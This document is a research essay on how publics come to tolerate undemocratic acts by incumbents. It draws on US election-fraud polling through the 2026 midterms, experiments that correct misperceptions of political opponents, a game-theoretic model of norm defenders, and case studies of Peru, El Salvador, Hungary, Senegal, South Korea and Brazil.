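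These corrections may have done better than the fact-checks for other reasons. Respondents read five articles instead of four tweets, so they had far more information. They also had not just read fraud claims from politicians they liked. Raising confidence in general may be easier than undoing the effect of a claim heard a minute earlier. Researchers have since tried using conversations with AI to correct beliefs about fraud, and such conversations can at least go into more detail than a tweet.

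The message about Republican judges fits an earlier experiment by Clayton and Willer, which Carey and colleagues summarise. Republicans gained more confidence in the 2020 result when Republicans vouched for it than when other people did. Outside an experiment, this kind of correction depends on politicians willing to contradict their own side, and few prominent ones were in late 2020.

### Expectations before the 2026 midterms

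In October 2026, most Americans were not confident that Trump would accept the midterm results if Republicans lost, according to ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll, a wide majority of voters largely trusted that the results would be accurate, but many worried that Republicans could try to overturn them, according to Political Wire's *Most Voters Believe the Midterm Elections Will Be Accurate* (2026).

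Some of the distrust that autumn came from fear that the result would be overturned, not from claims of fraud. Democratic voters' confidence that officials would count the votes accurately had fallen from 75% in 2022 to 55%, according to AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026). One Democrat in Illinois told AP he feared Trump and other Republicans might intimidate voters or seize ballots. A drop in overall confidence therefore doesn't show that a campaign alleging fraud is working.

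Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as Trump's authoritarianism, commissioned a YouGov poll of 806 voters, conducted between 9 and 20 October. Summarising the results for the group in *NEW POLL*, Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026) report that about one in five voters believed in what the group calls election denialism. They also report that Trump had failed to convince "even a plurality of Republicans" that the election would be fraudulent or that federal intervention might be justified. The group wanted to show that his campaign was failing and said so in its headline, so its findings are worth checking against another source.

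A poll by YouGov and *The Economist* a few days later gives a very different impression of Republicans. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) reports that this share expects enough fraud to determine control of Congress, which if anything sounds like a stricter test than whether an election is fraudulent. The difference is probably too large to be chance, even allowing for the small number of Republicans among 806 voters. Since the same company conducted both polls, the most likely explanations are how the questions were worded and how each poll treated people who were unsure.

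Protect Democracy seems to have been right that most of the country was unconvinced. The Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the answer, also found in *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.* (2026) that most voters expected well-run midterms. Protect Democracy's claim about Republicans looks too optimistic. But people can expect fraud without backing federal intervention, and no independent poll contradicts the group on support for intervention. In February, 13% of adults told States United that Trump should be able to order new midterms. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would make up less than half of the party.

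### After the defeat

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Trump had said a week earlier that he would respect the results "if they're honest elections", as Schneid reported, but he accepted them for only a few days. By 9 November he was writing about suspiciously large "dumps" of early votes and blaming voting machines. He did not say which machines or offer evidence of improper ballots, according to AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026). Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, reported in *Trump's 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) that courts and auditors had found no irregularities.

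After the 2026 midterms, 52% of Republicans trusted that officials had counted the votes accurately, according to a poll by the University of California San Diego. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reported that the share had been more than 80% after the party's 2024 victory and 22% in a similar poll after the 2020 election. Fewer than half of Republicans called the midterms free and fair, while 66% of all Americans thought they were fair. Thad Kousser, who co-directs the university's election centre, said that a swing of about 10 percentage points between winning and losing would be closer to ideal than the 30 points seen among Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* found that most Republican voters suspected cheating had affected the midterms, while most voters overall did not.

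States United questioned the same 1,222 people shortly before and shortly after the election, which better shows the combined effect of the defeat and the new claims. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 34% to 39%, while confidence among Democrats rose from 56% to 73%. Trump posted his claims about the machines early in the second round of interviews, so some people answered before seeing them. Still, the 5-point rise is small next to the collapse of 2020, and much of the Republican distrust predated the election.

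Several things may have limited the change. In 2020, Trump claimed victory on election night and kept claiming it, whereas in 2026 he accepted defeat and then gave vague reasons for changing his mind. High-profile losing candidates conceded, which gave Republicans the kind of message from their own side that had raised confidence when tested in experiments. The size of the defeat probably mattered too. A few close states can decide a presidential election, but Trump would have had to overturn many separate results at once to take back Congress.

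The midterms were therefore a poor test of tolerance. Trump offered his supporters a claim of fraud but no serious plan to reverse the result, so they never had to decide whether to back one. They may still hear more fraud claims, and in the San Diego poll, only 15% of Republicans said that politicians were talking about voter fraud too much. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Trump and his allies lost on Election Day*, reported that Trump and his allies intend to pursue election fraud cases in 2027, after Democrats take control of Congress. Prosecuting real fraud is lawful, but repeated cases could sustain suspicion until the next election that Republicans lose, even if few end in convictions.

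## How beliefs about opponents and fellow citizens affect tolerance

People who value democracy may still tolerate an undemocratic act if they expect the other party to commit one when it next holds power. A voter who thinks the opposition will pack the Supreme Court the next time it wins may see little point in objecting when the president packs it now. Similarly, someone who dislikes a postponed election may do nothing about it if other citizens don't seem to mind. A campaign could therefore make people more tolerant by changing what they believe about others, without changing what they want.

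### The fear of being the only side that keeps the rules

Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, argue that fear that opponents will subvert democracy helps explain why citizens vote away democracies they say they cherish. In a Springer Nature post with the same title, they call the problem a "subversion dilemma", after the security dilemma between states, where a country may attack first because it fears an attack. They also compare it to a prisoners' dilemma, but their argument better fits an assurance game, where each side prefers to keep the rules as long as the other does. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so learning that your opponents are honest gives you no reason to be honest yourself.

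For example, suppose a voter values the outcome at 3 if both parties keep the rules, 2 if only the voter's own party breaks them, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the opponents do. If p is the chance that the opponents will break the rules, the voter gets 3(1 − p) on average if their own party keeps the rules and 2(1 − p) + p if it breaks them. Keeping the rules is better when p is below one half, so a voter who puts the chance at 40% wants their party to play fair, but would want it to cheat if something raised that estimate to 60%. In Graham and Svolik's model, the higher estimate shrinks the gap in misconduct that the voter sees, M₁ − M₂, while δ stays the same.

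Braley and colleagues began with a survey of 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning rallies and limiting polling stations. Dizikes (2023) reports in *False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy* that Democrats on average thought Republicans would be willing to take 5.0 of the seven actions, but Republicans said they would take 1.2. Republicans expected 5.2 from Democrats, who said 1.5. People who expected more violations from their opponents were also more willing to commit them, even after the researchers accounted for dislike of the other party, strength of party identity, extreme policy views and ethnic antagonism.

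These numbers probably overstate the gap, because they compare people's guesses about their opponents with what those opponents admit about themselves. Partisans in Goldman and colleagues' surveys relaxed their standards once their own president was in office, and few of them would have predicted doing so. The survey also can't show whether people's beliefs about opponents came before their own willingness to break the rules, since people who are willing to break them may assume that everyone else is too.

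Random assignment deals with that last problem. In an experiment with 2,543 people, Braley and colleagues asked seven questions about whether the other side would break democratic norms, and after each answer told a randomly chosen group what people on that side had said. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who got this feedback rated their opponents' willingness to break norms at 0.40, compared with 0.64 for those who did not. If this scale is comparable to the counts in the survey, the accurate answer was about 0.2, so the feedback removed around half of the error. Even so, it made people less willing to break democratic norms themselves, less willing to vote for candidates who broke them, and warmer towards the other party. A second experiment, with 1,848 people, found similar results using a format that made later questions harder to anticipate.

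The finding has also held up outside the American two-party system. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany with small changes to suit a country with many parties. Willingness to break democratic norms was 0.25 among people who received no correction and 0.19 among those who received one, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is slightly larger than in the original. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*.

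Correcting politicians' misperceptions of the other party's supporters may also reduce their tolerance for undemocratic acts. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found this effect among American legislators in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*. An incumbent may need legislators' votes to enlarge a court or move an election.

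These corrections all concern ordinary supporters of the other party, but politicians decide whether to pack courts. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people judge the other party's voters partly by what its leaders and most visible supporters do. Democrats who watched the attack on the Capitol, for example, had some reason to think that many Republicans approved of it. Even after learning that most Republican voters support fair elections, a Democrat can still fear Republican leaders. A Republican president accepting defeat would reassure such a person more than survey results would.

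### Twenty-five treatments compared

The strongest evidence on what reduces tolerance comes from the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a competition run from Stanford University and reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). Academics and campaigners proposed 252 short online treatments. Voelkel and colleagues chose 25 with the help of an expert panel and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Everyone answered the same questions afterwards, so the treatments can be compared directly.

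| Average rating, 0 to 100 | With no treatment | Treatments that lowered it | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 7% |
| Willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of one's own party | 52.5 | 6 | 42% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | 53% |

People who received no treatment were twice as willing to vote for an undemocratic candidate of their own party as to support undemocratic practices. The same gap between approval and vote choice appeared in the candidate-choice experiments.

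Braley and colleagues' correction reduced support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 scale points, more than any other treatment. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed, which ended with scenes from the attack on the US Capitol, had the second-largest effect, a reduction of 4.7 points. It also raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly because of its effect on the most conservative Republicans. A video of Democrats and Republicans learning that they had overestimated how much the other side dehumanised them reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points. The reduction was about the same for a 2020 advertisement in which the two candidates for governor of Utah appeared together and promised to honour the election result.

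Voelkel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between a treatment's effect on animosity toward the other party and its effect on support for undemocratic practices. Effects on animosity therefore explained only about 6% of the variation in effects on that support (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Academics surveyed beforehand had expected a correlation of 0.46. Many researchers have assumed that people tolerate undemocratic acts because they dislike the other party, in which case treatments that reduce the dislike should also reduce the tolerance.

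Some treatments even reduced animosity while increasing support for undemocratic practices. One told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an exhausted majority that is tired of political conflict, and it reduced animosity by 10.2 points. Another, which had people write about a likable person from the other party, also had both effects. The increases in support came from different political groups in different treatments, and nobody has a good explanation for them. Still, people can clearly feel friendlier towards opponents without becoming stricter about their own side's conduct, so a Republican who likes a Democratic neighbour may still want a Republican president to ignore a court.

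Animosity was more closely connected with votes. Treatments that reduced it tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates, with a correlation of 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that this is because deserting an undemocratic candidate can help the other party, which people accept more easily when they dislike that party less. The message about the exhausted majority, for example, made people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates even though it made them more supportive of undemocratic practices.

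Two reassuring treatments raised support for undemocratic practices. In one, people were told that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to do so, which should have made the opposition less frightening. The other corrected the belief that opponents would accept terrible events, such as many deaths from COVID-19, to improve their chances of winning an election. Correcting beliefs about whether opponents will keep democratic rules seems to work better than general good news about them, although one study can't establish why.

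### How long a correction lasts

Most of the benefit disappeared within about two weeks. When Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 people again, only one of the ten effects they rechecked on undemocratic practices or partisan violence was still detectable. On average, 7% of the initial effect on support for undemocratic practices remained, so even a reduction of 5.8 scale points would shrink to about 0.4. The effects on candidate support, which matter more for an election, lasted better. The researchers had never expected a single short treatment to produce lasting change, and wanted to find out which general approaches were worth repeating.

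Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical about the value of corrections in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They tracked 9,810 people's beliefs about the other party and found that these varied a great deal over time. They argue that such changeable beliefs are probably weakly held, and so unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. For many people, they estimate, this ordinary variation would overwhelm the effect of a correction within a month. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about opponents had no consistent effect on support for undemocratic practices.

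That is hard to reconcile with the results from Germany and the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. The reduction of 5.8 scale points was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an experiment with a few hundred people in each group would usually detect an effect that large. The most likely explanation is that corrections differ. Braley and colleagues had people commit to a guess and then corrected it, seven times in a row, on the same norms that the later questions covered. Their results show that this correction works for a short time, but other messages about reasonable opponents may not.

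### Would the reverse raise tolerance?

Incumbents usually want people to fear their opponents more. As Alexander Bor notes in the journal *Democratization*, some of them justify subverting democracy as an attempt to save it. Braley and colleagues found evidence that reassurance lowers tolerance for undemocratic acts. This makes raising fear look like a promising strategy, but it doesn't show that fear increases tolerance.

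Warnings about the other party can only raise people's fears so far, because people already expect their opponents to act undemocratically. If Democrats think Republicans would take five of seven undemocratic actions, a campaign can raise that estimate by at most two, whereas an accurate correction can lower it by nearly four. Most people in the experiments had also probably never seen survey results on how many of their opponents support democratic norms, but any American who follows politics has heard hundreds of times that the other party is a threat to democracy, so one more warning may make little difference.

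The closest evidence for the reverse effect comes from Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay's experiment on democratic hypocrisy, in which randomly chosen respondents listed ways the opposing party threatened them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) reports that this more than doubled the extra support people gave norm-eroding policies when their own party was in power. But the respondents were recalling fears they already had rather than acquiring new ones, and the threats could have concerned anything from taxes to religion. A direct test would give people a false or exaggerated account of their opponents' plans for democracy and measure tolerance afterwards. This would raise ethical problems, which may be one reason there is so little evidence.

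If an incumbent's supporters already fear and distrust the opposition, a campaign might also succeed just by maintaining that fear. The effects of corrections fade within weeks, perhaps because people forget them or because ordinary political news soon contradicts them. The incumbent would therefore only have to keep campaigning longer than whoever is trying to reassure those supporters.

### Objecting alone

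Citizens who oppose an undemocratic act also have to decide whether to act against it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which requires enough citizens to react together to violations. Someone who protests alone takes a risk and achieves nothing. Citizens also find it hard to agree on which violations deserve a response, because they want different things and a particular violation hurts some more than others.

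In the model in Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), citizens can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel. But each citizen judges the government from private experience, such as how well they are doing themselves, and can't be sure that others have had the same experience or drawn the same conclusion. A cancelled election makes coordination easier than a packed court does, because everyone knows when the election was due and can see that it wasn't held.

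Suppose that 60 out of 100 citizens object to postponing an election, and that each of the 60 would join a protest if they expected at least 30 people to come. If they know how many others object, all 60 turn up. If they believe that only 20 people object, nobody turns up, and the lack of protest seems to confirm their belief. An incumbent who can create this false belief can prevent the protest without convincing anyone that the postponement is acceptable.

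In practice, people differ in how many others must protest before they will join. A few will protest however many others they expect to see, their presence may draw in people who needed only a few others there, and the crowd can grow until the true level of opposition becomes obvious. A false impression of public opinion is therefore easily corrected when people can see each other. It should last longer where the police break up small gatherings early, or where people learn about public opinion mostly from a screen.

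### When people resent those who object

Objectors may also worry that their neighbours will blame them for causing trouble. Topaz's paper uses a mathematical model, with no field data, to explore what could happen if many people dislike political conflict more than broken norms.

The model has three kinds of behaviour. Defenders confront those who break democratic norms, disruptors break them, and a "non-punishing public" excuses the disruptors while penalising the defenders for confronting them. Anyone can switch between the three. Each behaviour spreads when it does better than average:

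ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of people who behave in way i, ẋᵢ is how fast that share is changing, πᵢ is the payoff from that behaviour, and π̄ is the average payoff. A payoff could be votes, approval or access to office.

Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if they were the only two groups. In one version of the model, the three behaviours replace each other in turn, as in rock, paper, scissors. Defenders drive back the disruptors. Once the danger seems over, defending democracy looks like needless quarrelling, and people move to the non-punishing side, leaving few defenders when the disruptors return.

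In the other version, excusing the disruptors pays well enough that the defenders can disappear entirely. This happens when:

c_P ≥ b_D / (1 + a_D/c_A)

Each quantity measures how fast a behaviour grows or declines while it is still rare. Among disruptors, c_P is how fast excusing them spreads and b_D is how fast defending spreads. Among the non-punishing public, a_D is how fast defending declines and c_A is how fast disruption spreads. If b_D, a_D and c_A all equal 1, the threshold is 0.5. The defenders then vanish even though their advantage over the disruptors is twice as large as the public's.

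The results depend on details that are hard to check against real politics. Topaz simulated the rock, paper, scissors version with 1,000 people and did not let a behaviour return once the last person had abandoned it. Defenders took over completely in 73% of those runs, usually because the non-punishing public died out first. When lost behaviours could return, disruptors kept regaining a majority, and in populations of 1,000 or more they held one between 19% and 45% of the time. The second set seems closer to real politics, because another politician can always try disruption again.

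The model's central assumption is that the people who excuse broken norms also penalise those who object. Topaz acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly, but there is separate evidence for each half. Voters punish their own side only weakly, and studies have found that uncivil television debates lower political trust and that extreme protest tactics reduce support for a movement. In the United States in the 1960s, violence started by protesters led to an electoral backlash, while nonviolent protest did not. Because these findings concern rudeness, disruption and violence, they give little reason to think that the public would resent a lawsuit or a peaceful march against a cancelled election. The model therefore probably applies best when an incumbent can make the opposition look violent.

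### Mistaking what most people think

A false impression of majority opinion could convince people who object to an undemocratic act that too few others would join them and that most would resent them for speaking up. Automated accounts that imitate a majority could encourage this impression without making any argument about courts or elections.

Direct evidence on tolerance is scarce, but people misjudge their own side on related questions. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, an overview of recent research, describes work by You and Lee, who found that partisans feel more pressure from their own side to hate the other party than most of them would like. Correcting that impression reduced both affective polarization and support for partisan violence. Similarly, Pradella found in survey data that partisans reported more empathy for opponents than they expected from others in their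 party. Both findings are about hostility, though, and people could misjudge how much their party hates its opponents but correctly judge how it views a court bill.

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge included a treatment closer to the question. Participants read an article in which a leader of their own party rejected violence and undemocratic actions, and which reported that more than 90% of the party's supporters did too. Support for partisan violence fell by 1.6 scale points. The treatment had a smaller effect on support for undemocratic practices, ranking eighth of the 25 treatments on that outcome. Because the article combined a leader's opinion with a statement about the majority, the effects of the two can't be separated. The outcomes were also measures of approval, whereas the coordination argument predicts a change in behavior. People who learn that they are in the majority may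 join a protest against a postponed election without changing their opinion of it.

Reliable polls can correct a false impression if people hear about them and believe them. For example, the States United poll on cancelling the midterms could have shown people who opposed the idea that most of the country opposed it too. But a would-be protester still couldn't tell from such a poll how many of that majority would join a protest.

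## What the public did when incumbents broke the rules

People in survey experiments judge invented politicians, and their answers have no real consequences. Polls and elections give some record of how the public reacted when real incumbents closed parliaments, removed judges or refused to accept defeat. In Peru in 1992 and El Salvador since 2021, most people accepted what the incumbent did. Hungary's democracy eroded slowly from 2010 until voters removed the government in 2026. In Senegal, South Korea and Brazil, the incumbent's attempt failed.

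These six cases are suited to testing explanations that are supposed to hold everywhere, and to checking whether attempts at persuasion came before or after the public accepted an act. They can't show how often the public tolerates undemocratic acts. They are useful to compare because they are well known and turned out differently, but that also means three failures out of six is not a failure rate. The list also leaves out every incumbent who considered breaking the rules and decided against it, perhaps because he expected voters to punish him.

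### Peru: a president closes Congress

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori suspended Peru's constitution and dissolved Congress. He accused legislators of blocking economic reform and the fight against terrorism, and he accused judges of corruption. The armed forces confirmed their support the next day. Soldiers temporarily took over news agencies and radio stations and closed one station that had broadcast a call for civil disobedience, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994).

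Inflation in Peru had reached about 7,650% in 1990, and political violence killed 3,452 people that year as the state fought guerrilla groups such as the Maoist Shining Path. President Fujimori's party held only 46 of the 242 seats in Congress. In Lima polls reported by Pérez Crespo (2010) in *Democracia autoritaria*, Fujimori's approval rose from 53% in March 1992 to 81% in April. Of the respondents, 51% called his break with the constitution democratic, and 33% called it dictatorial.

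Other pollsters found a smaller rise. The Lima analyst Manuel Torrado recorded a rise of 15 percentage points, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's Fujimori Confounds Expectations by Retaining Popular Support After Coup*. The polling firm Datum recorded 11, according to Quigley's *Peru's President More Popular Than Ever After Shutting Congress*. Fujimori clearly became more popular, but the often-quoted rise of 28 points is the largest of the three estimates.

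The coup soon became less popular than the president. Support for the coup fell from 71.7% in April to 40.9% in June, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada reported, while *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru* puts Fujimori's approval above 60% until mid-1993. Even in late April, a poll found that 90% of Peruvians wanted a return to constitutional government. Many people were apparently glad to lose that Congress but still wanted to have one. Under foreign pressure, Fujimori held an election for a new Congress in November, which his alliance won.

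Much of the persuasion came before the coup. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup*, a Western diplomat credited the president's "cleverly orchestrated campaign of many months to discredit Congress". By December 1991, 67% of people in Lima thought Congress and the courts were doing a bad job against the guerrillas, and 58% thought the president was doing a good one. But Peruvians already had plenty of reasons to despise their politicians, so it is hard to know how much the campaign added. Pérez Crespo doubts that manipulation explains Fujimori's popularity in general. Fujimori's approval was lowest in the second half of the 1990s, when his government was best able to manipulate politics.

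A later president's experience suggests that contempt for Congress could have produced most of the rise by itself, without any desire for a dictator. In 2019, Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress using a constitutional power, although some legislators disputed his right to do so. Quigley reports that Vizcarra's approval rose from 52% to 82% in a month, and 85% of Peruvians supported the decision.

### El Salvador: popular before the gangs were gone

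President Nayib Bukele's party won two thirds of the seats in El Salvador's legislature in February 2021. On 1 May, the day the new legislature first met, it dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Bukele's supporters argued that the judges had endangered lives by striking down his pandemic restrictions. In September, the replacement judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which earlier judges had understood the constitution to forbid. He won that term in February 2024 with almost 85% of the vote. In July 2025, legislators removed the limit on re-election, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and brought the next presidential election forward to 2027.

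Foreign commentary often describes this as Salvadorans trading democracy for safety. The government counted about 18 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021 and about 2 in 2024. Its count leaves out some deaths, including killings by police, but the fall was real and very large.

The order of events only partly fits the idea of a bargain. Bukele didn't begin mass arrests until March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. By then his party had removed the judges, and his new court had cleared the way for his re-election. People who accepted those acts in 2021 could not have been repaying him for defeating the gangs, which he had not yet done. But the homicide rate had already fallen by more than half since 2018, which was probably one reason he was so popular. In December 2021, the US Treasury alleged that his officials had secretly negotiated with gang leaders to keep killings down,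 which Bukele denied. If the allegation is true, voters were rewarding him for the drop in homicides without knowing what had caused it.

About 90% of Salvadorans approved of the government in 2023, according to the regional survey Latinobarómetro. Police have jailed more than 80,000 people under the state of emergency, many of them on little evidence, so some critics may be afraid to answer interviewers truthfully. But Bukele's share of the vote in the 2024 election, which used a secret ballot, was nearly as high as the government's approval rate.

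As in Peru, persuasion came first. Bukele spent much of 2020 attacking the judges on social media and television. He had built his career on attacking the two parties that had governed for three decades, and former presidents from both had faced corruption charges. Nobody with the power to stop him tried, because his legislators owed him their seats and the army and police were on his side.

### Hungary: sixteen years and one election

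Hungarians elected Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, in 2010 with 53% of the list vote. They had good reason to want a change. The previous prime minister had been caught on tape admitting that his government lied about the economy, and the financial crisis had hit the country hard. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution, though it had not campaigned on doing so. Within two years, it had written a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, forced many older judges to retire and redrawn the electoral system. Orbán said these changes completed Hungary's break with communism.

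By early 2012, fewer than a fifth of all Hungarian adults said they would vote for Fidesz, according to Ipsos, although many of the rest were undecided. The party recovered after it cut household energy bills in 2013, and the opposition was too divided to benefit from its unpopularity. In 2014, Fidesz won 45% of the vote, which its new electoral system turned into two thirds of the seats. Most voters had chosen someone else, so the result does not show that Hungarians had accepted the changes.

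Fidesz also gained more control of the media over the same years. In 2010, it set up a media regulator and filled it with its own nominees. Public broadcasters became reliably pro-government, and state advertising went to friendly companies. In 2018, the owners of more than 400 news outlets gave them to a single pro-government foundation. Before the 2022 election, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on state television.

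Most of Fidesz's persuasion therefore came after its main changes to the courts and the constitution. Government billboards and news programmes usually warned about migrants, the financier George Soros and, from 2022, an opposition that would supposedly drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, rather than discussing the courts. In Graham and Svolik's model, such messages make voting for the other side less appealing without mentioning misconduct.

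Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority. Orbán conceded on election night. Magyar, who had belonged to the Fidesz elite until 2024, became known through an online interview and then toured towns that the opposition had neglected. He talked mostly about corruption, hospitals and the cost of living. Fidesz politicians shared AI-generated videos attacking him during the campaign. Fidesz might have done worse without the videos, so its defeat doesn't show that they were useless. It does show that an incumbent can lose over the cost of living even with new tools and most of a country's media on its side.

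### Three incumbents who failed

On 3 February 2024, hours before the official campaign was due to begin, Senegal's president, Macky Sall, called off the presidential election set for 25 February. He said a dispute over how judges had approved the candidates put the vote's credibility at risk. Two days later, police removed opposition members from parliament, and the remaining members voted 105 to 1 to hold the election in December, which would have kept Sall in office for most of another year.

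Senegal has no regular approval polls, but Sall's coalition had already fallen just short of a majority in the 2022 parliamentary election. When he delayed the 2024 presidential election, people protested at once, and at least three died as police broke up the crowds. Some of Sall's own allies resigned. On 15 February, the Constitutional Council annulled the delay, and Sall accepted the ruling. The country voted on 24 March, and Bassirou Diomaye Faye, an opposition candidate released from jail ten days earlier, won with 54%.

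On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. He said he was protecting the country from pro-North Korean forces, and accused the opposition of paralysing the government with budget cuts and impeachments. Few people believed him, and only 19% of South Koreans had approved of his performance in the last Gallup Korea poll before the declaration. Citizens gathered outside the assembly while legislators climbed over its fence, and the soldiers sent to stop them were visibly reluctant to use force. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and he agreed to lift it before dawn.

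By mid-December, Yoon's approval had fallen to 11%, and 75% of South Koreans wanted him impeached. The assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him unanimously in April 2025, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026.

Yoon's case for martial law won more support after martial law had failed. He began claiming that hackers could have manipulated South Korean elections, and conservative video channels spread the claim. His party's leaders attacked the investigators and the courts. By mid-January, Gallup Korea found that support for his removal had fallen to 57% and that his party was slightly ahead of the main opposition party. Some of this was ordinary party loyalty returning after a shock, but it was still a large change in five weeks. It came too late to help him stay in office.

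Jair Bolsonaro, by contrast, had prepared the public for years. As president of Brazil, he repeatedly claimed that electronic voting machines were open to fraud, but he did not persuade most people. In July 2022, 79% of Brazilians told the pollster Datafolha that they trusted the machines at least a little. On 30 October, he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 50.9% to 49.1%.

The speaker of the lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro's, recognised the result that night. Many of Bolsonaro's other allies had just won seats in votes cast on the same machines. When his party asked the electoral court to throw out votes from older machines, the court refused and fined it. Bolsonaro also talked to the heads of the armed forces about a decree to overturn the result, and the commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to take part. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took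 office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in the capital. Datafolha found that 93% of Brazilians condemned the attack. In an online survey by AtlasIntel, about 18% approved of it, but about 40% did not believe that Lula had won more votes. As in the United States, many more people doubted the result than approved of violence over it. The Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison in September 2025.

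| Case | Standing beforehand | Party and legislature | Courts | Security forces | When most persuasion came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | 53% approval | Congress opposed him | Closed, then purged | Backed him | Before |
| El Salvador, from 2021 | Very popular | Backed him | Replaced | Backed him | Before |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | 53% of the vote in 2010 | Backed him | Filled with allies over time | Not involved | After |
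| Senegal, 2024 | Coalition just short of a majority | Voted for the delay | Annulled the delay | Broke up protests | Very little |
| South Korea, 2024 | 19% approval | Reversed martial law | Removed him | Obeyed reluctantly | After |
| Brazil, 2022–23 | 49.1% of the vote | Key allies accepted defeat | Upheld the result | Two of three commanders refused | Before |

The timing of persuasion doesn't distinguish the incumbents who succeeded from those who failed. Fujimori and Bolsonaro both spent a long time discrediting an institution before they acted against it, but only Fujimori succeeded. Every incumbent who failed faced an independent court, while the successful ones had closed, replaced or slowly filled theirs. The successful incumbents were also more popular when they began. Six cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the courts and how much from popularity, especially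 since popular leaders find it easier to take over a court.

### Does good performance buy tolerance?

Peru and El Salvador suggest that people forgive leaders who solve serious problems. In *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, Frederiksen (2022) tested this idea with candidate-choice experiments in Mexico, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Britain and the United States. More than 14,000 people rated how likely they were to support invented candidates, on a scale from 1 to 5. The candidates varied at random in their competence and in whether they had violated democratic principles.

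There are two ways competence could help an undemocratic candidate. It could make people more likely to support any candidate, whatever he does to democracy. Or it could also make them mind the violation less, so that a highly competent candidate loses little or nothing for it. The analysis separates the two:

support = α + β₁(undemocratic) + β₂(competence) + β₃(undemocratic × competence)

If voters excused misconduct by competent candidates, β₃ would be positive and offset part of the penalty β₁. Frederiksen expected this but didn't find it. When they behaved undemocratically, competent candidates lost about as much support as incompetent ones.

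Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023) reanalyzed the result in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, estimating how often people would say they were "very unlikely" to support a candidate. Among the least competent candidates, the figure was about 26% for democratic candidates and 30% for undemocratic ones. Among the most competent, it was about 16% and 20%. The figure was 4 percentage points higher for undemocratic candidates in both groups, but fewer people ruled out the most competent undemocratic candidates than the least competent democratic ones. The main results held when the researchers dropped people who had rushed through the survey or used only each person's first two answers.

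In the voting model, competence gives voters something to weigh against democracy, but the weight they place on democracy, δ, stays the same. Someone who votes for Bukele because the streets are safe may dislike what he did to the courts as much as someone who votes against him does. If so, voters' tolerance of him depends on his continued success, and they could turn against him without first changing their minds about the courts.

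Government performance fits later public support in these cases better than it fits the first reactions. In Peru, Datum recorded Fujimori's highest approval, 81%, when police captured the leader of Shining Path five months after the coup. Mauceri, in *Return of the caudillo*, attributes Fujimori's lasting popularity and his re-election in 1995, with over 64% of the vote, largely to the end of hyperinflation and the fall in violence. But Peruvians had already applauded the coup in April 1992, when the war was still going badly, so they were responding to a promise of improvement. In Hungary, by contrast, inflation passed 25% in early 2023, growth stalled, and a government that had survived a decade of criticism over courts and newspapers lost its voters.

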